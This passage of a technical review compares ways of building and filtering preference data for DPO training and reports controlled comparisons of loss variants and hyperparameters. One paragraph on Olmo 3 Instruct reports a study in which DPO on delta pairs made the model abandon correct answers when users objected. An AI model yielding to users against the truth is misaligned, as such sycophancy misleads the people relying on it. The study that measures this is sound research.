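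Another experiment used a more realistic mixture based on HH, in which a quarter of the responses came from the original dataset and the SFT model generated the rest. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters. Filtering raised its win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4o, from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness prompts and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness prompts. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the differences are several times the standard error, which is stronger statistical support than most of the later filtering papers offer.

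### Judging a prompt by its worst response

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) look at the rejected response instead. They reason that an unclear prompt makes a model guess, so its responses vary widely and some are bad. If even the worst of many responses is good, the prompt is probably sound. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt if its rejected response is long and has a high reward, and the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

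In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The reward model ArmoRM selected the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. RIP used the median of each of its three measures as the cut-off. The table compares RIP with other filters, using length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

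| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| Prompts with most tags | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B judges the prompt | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| Similar wording in both responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 |
| RIP without the reward gap | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 |

The filtered model's responses were slightly shorter than the unfiltered model's, so longer responses don't explain the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The reward gap adds little to the length-controlled score when the other two measures are already used.

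Removing weak prompts may not fully explain RIP's gains, though. GPT-4 rated 32% of the original prompts as low in quality and none of those that RIP kept, so the filter does remove them. But when a much larger model judged the prompts directly, the result on AlpacaEval 2 was worse than with no filter. On Arena-Hard, that direct filter scored within about a point of RIP, which is less than the benchmark's margin of error. RIP's 12-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 probably comes from something about the responses.

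Filtering may help because the rejected responses in the unfiltered data are too poor to be useful for training. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping every prompt and choosing a rejected response from the bottom quarter of the ranking instead of the lowest-ranked one. The AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed, from 48.4 to 48.2, and the Arena-Hard score rose to 40.7. Better rejected responses alone therefore don't reproduce the gain from filtering.

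They also filtered on one measure at a time and checked the results with ArmoRM on a validation set. Selecting for high-reward rejected responses helped about five times as much as selecting for high-reward chosen ones. This seems to contradict Morimura's argument, but the data differ. Here each chosen response was the best of 64 attempts, which is nearly always good, so screening the chosen responses could add little. Their quality varied much more in Morimura's datasets.

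The same difference helps explain why RIP favours small reward gaps while Deng and colleagues favour wide ones. In UltraFeedback, the label is often doubtful when the external margin is small. In the WildChat data, ArmoRM assigned the labels itself after comparing 64 responses, so a small gap mostly means all the responses were of similar quality.

*When Data is the Algorithm* reports that "RIP-style" filtering lowered average benchmark scores by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen on a newer version of HelpSteer. That test kept the pairs with the widest reward gaps, the reverse of what RIP does, so it is no evidence against RIP. (An appendix to the RIP paper may have caused the confusion, since it prints the gap threshold with the inequality sign the wrong way round.)

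On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, RIP raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2 to 34.6. This version used only one of the three measures, the length of the rejected response, and kept prompts where it was at least 1,303 characters, so the result is hardly a test of prompt quality.

The method also worked on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with responses from that model and the same cut-offs. The length-controlled win rate rose from 54.3 to 67.7 and the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9, both larger gains than the 8B model's. This suggests that filtering does more than protect weak models from material beyond their capacity, since the larger model should otherwise have gained less. But the filter kept 44% of the prompts for the 70B model and only 23% for the 8B one. Part of that difference arises because the 70B model wrote 32 responses per prompt rather than 64, and the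 worst of 32 is usually less bad than the worst of 64. The rest may well come from clear prompts that only the larger model can answer reliably, which RIP would discard for the smaller model as if they were bad prompts.

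## Producing better responses instead of selecting among existing pairs

A filter can only keep or drop responses that some model has already written, so it can't supply a good response when all the responses to a prompt are poor. Several researchers therefore vary which models write the responses, how many responses each prompt gets, and which two become a pair. These researchers disagree about whether the chosen response has to be good or only better than the rejected one.

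### The ratio of chosen to rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy minimises the DPO loss without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators. Let $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the best policy is:

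$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take any two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Pairs with $y_1$ chosen occur in proportion to $\pi_c(y_1)\,\pi_r(y_2)$, and pairs with $y_2$ chosen in proportion to $\pi_c(y_2)\,\pi_r(y_1)$. The loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference, $\sigma(m)$, equals the share of these pairs in which $y_1$ is chosen. That happens when the implicit reward of every response is $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant, and solving for the policy gives the formula. DPO therefore favours whatever is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected.

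Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, even if the response is good. If a response does appear, its probability rises when it is preferred in the data more often than the current policy predicts, and falls when it is preferred less often.

This theorem assumes that training adjusts the probability of each response independently. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on one clear explanation can make other clear explanations more likely. Without such generalisation, DPO would have no effect on new prompts. Responses missing from the dataset can also gain probability when both responses in a pair lose it.

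The formula for the best policy assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, every pair contains both, and annotators prefer the better one 73% of the time. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives each response 50%, the true DPO optimum gives the better response 73%. The formula gives it 88%, because it treats the two responses as independent when the rejected one is always the one the annotators passed over. UltraFeedback has a similar dependence, since GPT-4's ratings decide which of a prompt's responses becomes the chosen one. Independence is more realistic when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

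### Raising chosen and rejected quality separately

Pan and colleagues tested the role of each response on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five responses to each prompt in two datasets, Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) and UltraFeedback (41,633), and ranked them from best to worst with a reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
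|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | None | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst adds only 2.9. But improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so these results alone don't separate the effects of quality and gap size. In a further test, the researchers kept the chosen responses identical and swapped the rejected ones, which widened the average reward gap from 1.34 to 4.51 and added 0.8 points. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

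They also studied an extreme case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They prove that when β is small, DPO in this case is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. This is because every pair has a weight of about 0.5 and the gradients of a policy's log-probabilities average to zero over its own responses, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing to the average gradient. The experiments match the proof fairly well. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8.

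### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a preference pair can improve a model even if the model could already write something better than both responses, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way.

The first experiment used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the original average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in each response left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference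 between the paired responses, far beyond the number of headings in the examples, which helps only if more of the chosen feature is better.

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT again. The Tülu 3 developers had built their preference data from strong models' responses and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct write every chosen response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct write every rejected one, without using a judge to rate them. The next table gives averages on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and chat.

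| Chosen over rejected | Average of the chosen model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | n/a | 63.0 |

Model size was a good substitute for a judge in this case. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o slightly lowered the average, to 62.9.

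Geng and colleagues then paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 possible ways. Tülu's average score rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less probable during those runs, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was unlearning behaviour better than its own.

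They also prove a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model, two teachers and the ideal classifier are all vectors, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the ideal direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training improves the student, given enough dimensions and suitable settings, if:

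$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. Random errors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so they would make $s$ close to zero for most pairs of teachers. Real models' errors aren't random, so $s$ may be further from zero. For example, two models from one family may differ in habits unrelated to quality, and a student may already share those habits.

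Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. Pairs from two weak models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, improved Nemotron-8B about as much as pairs of verified right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers built pairs from Nemotron-4B's solutions, even marking wrong answers as preferred over right ones improved the score slightly. Training on each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers gave scores between 71.9% and 73.0%, compared with about 71.1% before training. This suggests that the correctness of the final answer contributes little to the training signal. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the labels, since Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels made their model worse.

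### Whether both views can hold

Pan and colleagues' formula can explain delta learning. If a student writes a good response 30% of the time, the model that writes the chosen responses 20% and the model that writes the rejected ones 10%, good responses are twice as common among the chosen responses as the rejected ones. The best policy then writes a good response 49% of the time with β at 1, and 68% with β at 0.5. SFT on the chosen responses would instead pull the student down towards 20%.

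Pan and colleagues also claim that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can be, which conflicts with delta learning. They support this with the case where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, in which the best policy matches the chosen distribution. If β is instead 0.1, a common setting, the best policy goes well beyond the chosen responses.

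The two papers' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both find that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping much once the gap is clear enough. Geng and colleagues also find that improving the chosen responses helps until they are about as good as those of the model being trained. Many of the lower-ranked responses in UltraFeedback come from old, weak models, so Pan and colleagues may have been testing the range in which the quality of chosen responses still matters. Comparing their five quality levels with Tülu's own responses would test this.

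How much better chosen responses help also depends on the benchmark. When Pan and colleagues improved the quality of UltraFeedback's chosen responses from low to best, scores rose by 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on the instruction-following test IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 makes up only one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average, but their Qwen 3B pairs still brought Tülu to 36.1 on it, about the same as Pan and colleagues' best data. Strong chosen responses are therefore apparently not essential on that benchmark either.

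### What else separates two models

The ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$ includes every difference between the models that wrote the responses, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label when the same two models write every pair:

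$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of responses from each model that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't weaken this correlation, but using many models does if the same model writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others.

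They replaced the responses in a preference dataset built for OLMo2-1B, in which a language model had judged responses from many models, with responses from one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on data from single model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias but also performed poorly, and formatting alone was enough to distinguish many of their chosen and rejected answers to maths problems.

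These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained OLMo-2-7B on single-pair data and scored 55.0, against 54.8 with the model's original preference dataset. The two papers used different pairs of generators and mostly different student models, so whether the method works probably depends on which models write the responses.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model's response was chosen. This beat the average single pair for three of four students. For Gemma-2-2B, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. That was still well below the gain from the original data, so diversity explains only part of the difference, and the judge may explain much of the rest.

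### Twenty-one ways to pair a model's own responses

Another option is to have the trained model write both responses in each pair. The SimPO paper's Instruct set-up and the iterative runs with BeeS did this, following the usual rule of pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this rule stops working when the model writes many responses. Increasing the number from 5 to 200 per prompt did not steadily improve the trained model and sometimes made it worse.

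For each prompt, they picked seven of the 200 responses: the lowest and highest in reward, the one nearest the mean, and the four nearest one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the versions trained with the highest-reward response as the chosen one.

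| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, Base | Llama-3-8B, Instruct | Mistral-7B, Base | Mistral-7B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 SD below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 SD above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 SD above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one, improves results for all four models by 0.7 to 5.0 points. The rejected response's exact position matters less than the paper's emphasis suggests, since one at the mean does nearly as well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chosen response matters a great deal. With the rejected response held at two standard deviations below the mean, moving the chosen one from the mean to two standard deviations above it raises that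 model's win rate from 38.8 to 48.2.

The lowest-scoring of 200 responses is often an outlier and may be so bad that the model learns only to avoid obvious failures. In support of this, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues interpret as overfitting. But when Yu and colleagues replaced the worst of 64 responses with one from the bottom quarter, the AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed, so the effect may depend on the model or the number of responses sampled.

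Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of only five. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well above the extreme low end.

### Recipes behind released models

LLM-jp-4 is a family of Japanese and English models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which their developers aligned with SFT and DPO and no reinforcement learning. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe how they built the preference data:

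1. The SFT model writes four responses to each prompt.
2. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
3. The developers keep a pair only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2.
4. For safety prompts, the scale runs from 1 to 5, the best score must be above 3, and the gap must be at least 1.
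5. They drop any pair in which one final answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This left 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the larger one. The rules match much of the research above. The minimum score protects the quality of the chosen response, the minimum gap ensures a clear difference, and the length limit removes the easiest shortcut. With only four responses per prompt, the worst is also rarely an extreme outlier. However, the rules reflect only what one team considered sensible, and their use doesn't show that other thresholds would have done worse.

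The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning for Olmo 3, and its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes a direct comparison with SFT. More SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3-32B made the Think version of the model worse. Pairing the same text with even worse responses and training with DPO made it better overall, though not on every test:

| Benchmark | 7B Think, SFT → DPO | 32B Think, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
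| AIME 2025 (maths) | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |

Olmo 3 Instruct uses a mixture of preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) list 125,000 delta pairs, with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. They found that the 7B model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%.

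Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student apparently picks up that difference from ordinary text, even though the data contain no open examples of giving in. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so changing the generators looks more promising than removing pairs.

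### Building pairs around a stated criterion

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, try to control what separates the two responses. Their method, CAPS, starts from a written standard such as "cite primary sources". A model writes prompts for which the standard might matter, and several models respond to them. One judge scores how well each response meets the standard, and a second scores overall quality without knowing the standard. CAPS keeps a prompt only if responses that meet the standard also tend to get higher overall scores. It then ranks the pairs partly by an attribution ratio:

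$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

$\Delta_A$ is the gap in the first judge's scores and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in the second's. If the responses differ by 2 on the standard but by 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4, so most of the difference probably comes from something other than the standard. CAPS drops the pair because the ratio is below 0.6.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 such pairs and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the base model scored 25.7%, the HelpSteer3 model 32.3% and the CAPS model 35.0%. Training on random pairs from the same pool of responses gave 29.7%, and training on pairs picked by the general judge alone gave 31.7%. On a Chinese legal benchmark, random pairs lowered the base model's score from 41.3 to 33.4, while CAPS raised it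 to 47.9. Generating varied responses was therefore not enough, and CAPS still relied heavily on selection. The lead over HelpSteer3 on IFBench could easily be chance, because the test has only about 300 prompts and each score comes from a single training run. The 14.5-point gap between CAPS and random pairs on the legal benchmark is much harder to explain by chance.

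## The case that neither change does much under controlled comparison

Many of the reported gains from variants and filters come from a single training run, compared with a DPO baseline whose settings came from another paper. A team that tries several ideas, tunes the best one and publishes it will often beat such a baseline even if the idea contributes nothing. A sceptic would therefore expect most gains to shrink when one team runs all the methods on the same code and data, tunes them equally and repeats each run. Several studies have carried out parts of this comparison, and their results mostly support the sceptic, with some important exceptions.

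### Twenty losses on grade-school maths

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each with different random seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the GSM8K training problems, and the score is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model gets exactly right. Even if no variant differed from DPO, about one of the 19 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to about 0.0026. The table shows some of the results.

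| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| cDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

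No variant is significantly better than DPO. Only SimPO differs significantly, and it is 11.5 points worse. Li compares this to a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which most published variants did no better than the original under equal conditions.

Even with a 7-billion-parameter model, which loss performs best depends on the scoring rule. SimPO comes first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%), if answers count only when they appear in the required format. When Li used a more flexible rule for finding the answer, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO fell to 81.0%, behind IPO and KTO.

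Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point, but the experiment is too small to support that figure. Accuracy typically varied by about two points between runs of the same loss. With five runs each and the corrected threshold, a variant would therefore have to beat DPO by roughly six points to count as significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points falls short of that, although Li claims in an appendix that the design can detect differences of one point. In a separate test with three runs per method, IPO's worst run scored 52.0% and DPO's best scored 49.6%, which suggests that at least one variant has a modest advantage on this task.

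The seeds add to the uncertainty. Because of a software fault, changing the seed did not change the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 objectives had the same final loss in all five runs. Yet the accuracy of every objective varied between runs. The significance tests depend on that variation, but the paper doesn't explain where it came from.

Li did not tune the variants separately, and SimPO's settings look poorly chosen. Li set its β to 0.1, a normal value for DPO, where β multiplies a sum over all the tokens in a response. In SimPO, β multiplies a per-token average, which is far smaller. Li also set the target margin γ to 0.5, five times β. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimPO's inventors recommend making γ half of β. At Li's ratio, a pair's weight falls below 0.5 only once the chosen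 response's tokens are on average about 148 times as probable as the rejected one's, compared with 1.65 times at the recommended ratio, so weights hardly ever fall that low. The 11.5-point deficit is therefore weak evidence against SimPO, though the same settings did well at 7B under the strict scoring rule.

The runs were also short, at about 150 updates each, judging by the settings in the paper. While the margins are close to zero, DPO, cDPO and IPO all push a pair in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push. They diverge as the margins grow, so a short run is unlikely to produce different models.

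Finally, the study provides no evidence about chat, where SimPO and WPO made their largest gains. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the five methods Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another, and on three general reasoning benchmarks the trained models were within 0.47 points. These results support the view that the loss barely affects abilities outside the training task. But the models were trained only on grade-school maths, so they had no opportunity to learn better chat responses, whichever loss was used.

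### Eight losses with separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested chat directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with eight losses, tuning each by trying at least six values of β and, for most, several learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each update. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days. The table gives the best Arena-Hard score for each loss, with confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 2 points either way. The SFT model scored 2.6.

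| Pairwise loss | Arena-Hard | Pointwise loss | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | ASFT | 13.5 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, while a pointwise loss also pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately, whatever the gap. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so this result would arise by chance one time in 70. The same split appeared with Mistral-7B, but with a 3-billion-parameter model the differences were small and mixed. In a summarisation task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

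Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss wastes capacity by continuing to move the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, which leaves less for the harder pairs. On very easy tasks the waste doesn't matter, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss helps much, which would explain why the difference appears only on tasks of medium difficulty.

The differences between the pairwise losses are close to the margin of error. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points here, compared with 7.5 points for Llama-3-8B in the SimPO paper. The two studies used slightly different base models, so the comparison is rough, but better tuning of DPO may account for much of the change. ORPO's position changes even more, from well below DPO in the SimPO paper to slightly ahead here. Moving ORPO's built-in SFT into a separate stage raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8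 to 24.1 in one test, where DPO scored 23.4. Adding a β setting, which ORPO originally lacked, raised its score by another 3.5 points in a different set-up.

The researchers appear to have chosen each loss's best settings on the same benchmarks they then reported, which favours losses with more settings to try. That bias is unlikely to explain the pairwise advantage. When they averaged the scores from each loss's three best settings instead of using only the best one, every pairwise loss still came out ahead on AlpacaEval 2.

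Fan and colleagues report that ξ-DPO beat SimPO even after several rounds of careful tuning for SimPO, although another variant, AlphaDPO, was slightly ahead of ξ-DPO in one set-up. But a developer who already uses a well-tuned pairwise loss would probably gain a few points at most by switching to another.

### How much the learning rate and β matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and β. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the 259,000 preference pairs of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference dataset used for Olmo 3 Instruct. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks.

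One of these is an Elo rating, as used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worse one. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which predicts a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

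The learning rate ranged from $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and β from 0.01 to 0.08, each only a factor of eight. The upper learning rates are high for DPO, though, and the 4B model did best on the chat benchmarks at $4 \times 10^{-7}$, below that range. Researchers who start from sensible values should see differences smaller than 295 points. Even so, a modest error in the learning rate could easily hide or mimic the effect of a new loss.

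The learning rate and β also interact. The DPO gradient includes β as a factor, so under plain gradient descent a smaller β slows training as well as letting the model move further from the reference policy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) removes this effect by dividing the loss by β, and shows that multiplying the learning rate by β then gives the same updates as before. An experiment that changes β at a fixed learning rate may therefore be measuring training speed. Some developers already tune these settings for each method. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, describes sweeps of the learning rate, β and batch size for DPO, a length-normalised version of it, and online DPO.

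The best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. Mahadik and colleagues trained the same SFT models on UltraFeedback with nine combinations of learning rate and β, and compared their average scores across all 11 benchmarks with those from training on Dolci. In the table, regret measures the drop in average score from using the other dataset's best settings. It is 0 if those settings are also the best of the nine and 1 if they are the worst.

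| Model | Best learning rate for Dolci (millionths) | Best learning rate for UltraFeedback (millionths) | Best β for Dolci | Best β for UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's settings on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's settings on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
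| 8B | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best settings on each dataset were the worst on the other. Many of the best values lie at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum could be outside it. The study also used only one training run per setting and one pair of datasets, which is too little to tell how common such reversals are.

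Model size also affected how the nine combinations ranked. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings were similar for the 0.6B and 1.7B models and similar among the three larger models, but the two groups' rankings were negatively correlated. This gives another possible explanation for SimPO's rise from last place to first in Li's study. Li used the same SimPO settings at every size, and they may suit the 7B model better.

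### Tuning the filtered and the full dataset

A filtered dataset may need different settings from the full one, partly because each pass over it takes fewer updates. With the same batch size, one pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates and one pass over Dolci takes 2,031, which may be part of why training on UltraFeedback works better with a higher learning rate. A filter that keeps a tenth of the pairs similarly reduces the number of updates unless the developer adds more passes. Many filters also select pairs with a large quality gap, which needed a larger β in the β-DPO experiments.

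In a hypothetical experiment, a model trained on the full dataset scores 30 at a high learning rate and 35 at a low one, while a model trained on the filtered half scores 34 and 32. Filtering seems to raise the score by four points at the high rate and lower it by three at the low rate. If each dataset gets its best setting, the full one wins by a point. Researchers who test only one setting can't tell which of these situations they are in.

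This affects much of the evidence for filtering. Deng and colleagues held β at 0.1 in most of their comparisons, and Gao and colleagues took their DPO scores from the SimPO paper. Settings that suit the full data may leave a model undertrained on a small subset, which would make the filter look worse than it is. But if the settings are too aggressive for the full data, the filtered run may score higher only because it stops sooner. A random subset of the same size controls for the number of updates but not for the difference in margins.

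Developers could reduce the compute needed to tune both datasets by starting many runs and finishing only the promising ones. After about 30% of a Dolci run, the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

### Which scores to use for tuning

Mahadik and colleagues also tested whether validation loss could replace benchmarks for choosing settings. They computed each trained model's DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and chose the settings with the lowest loss. Across all the benchmarks, these settings had an average regret of 0.53, about halfway between the best and worst settings. For the 0.6B model, they were the worst settings for chat. Because the DPO loss depends on β, they also compared learning rates at a fixed β, but the correlation between loss and benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five model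 sizes.

This doesn't necessarily undermine Selective DPO, which ranks pairs by validation loss. Mahadik and colleagues compare models by their average loss over many pairs, while Gao and colleagues compare pairs by their loss under the same scoring models. Loss can be unreliable for the first comparison and still work for the second. Suppose one model gives two held-out pairs margins of 1 and 3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The average losses are 0.18 and 0.52, so the first model looks much better, yet the first pair has the higher loss under both models. Selective DPO uses only that ranking. To undermine it, researchers would have to show that the ranking changes when the scoring models use a different learning rate or β, or that it does little to predict which pairs improve the final model.

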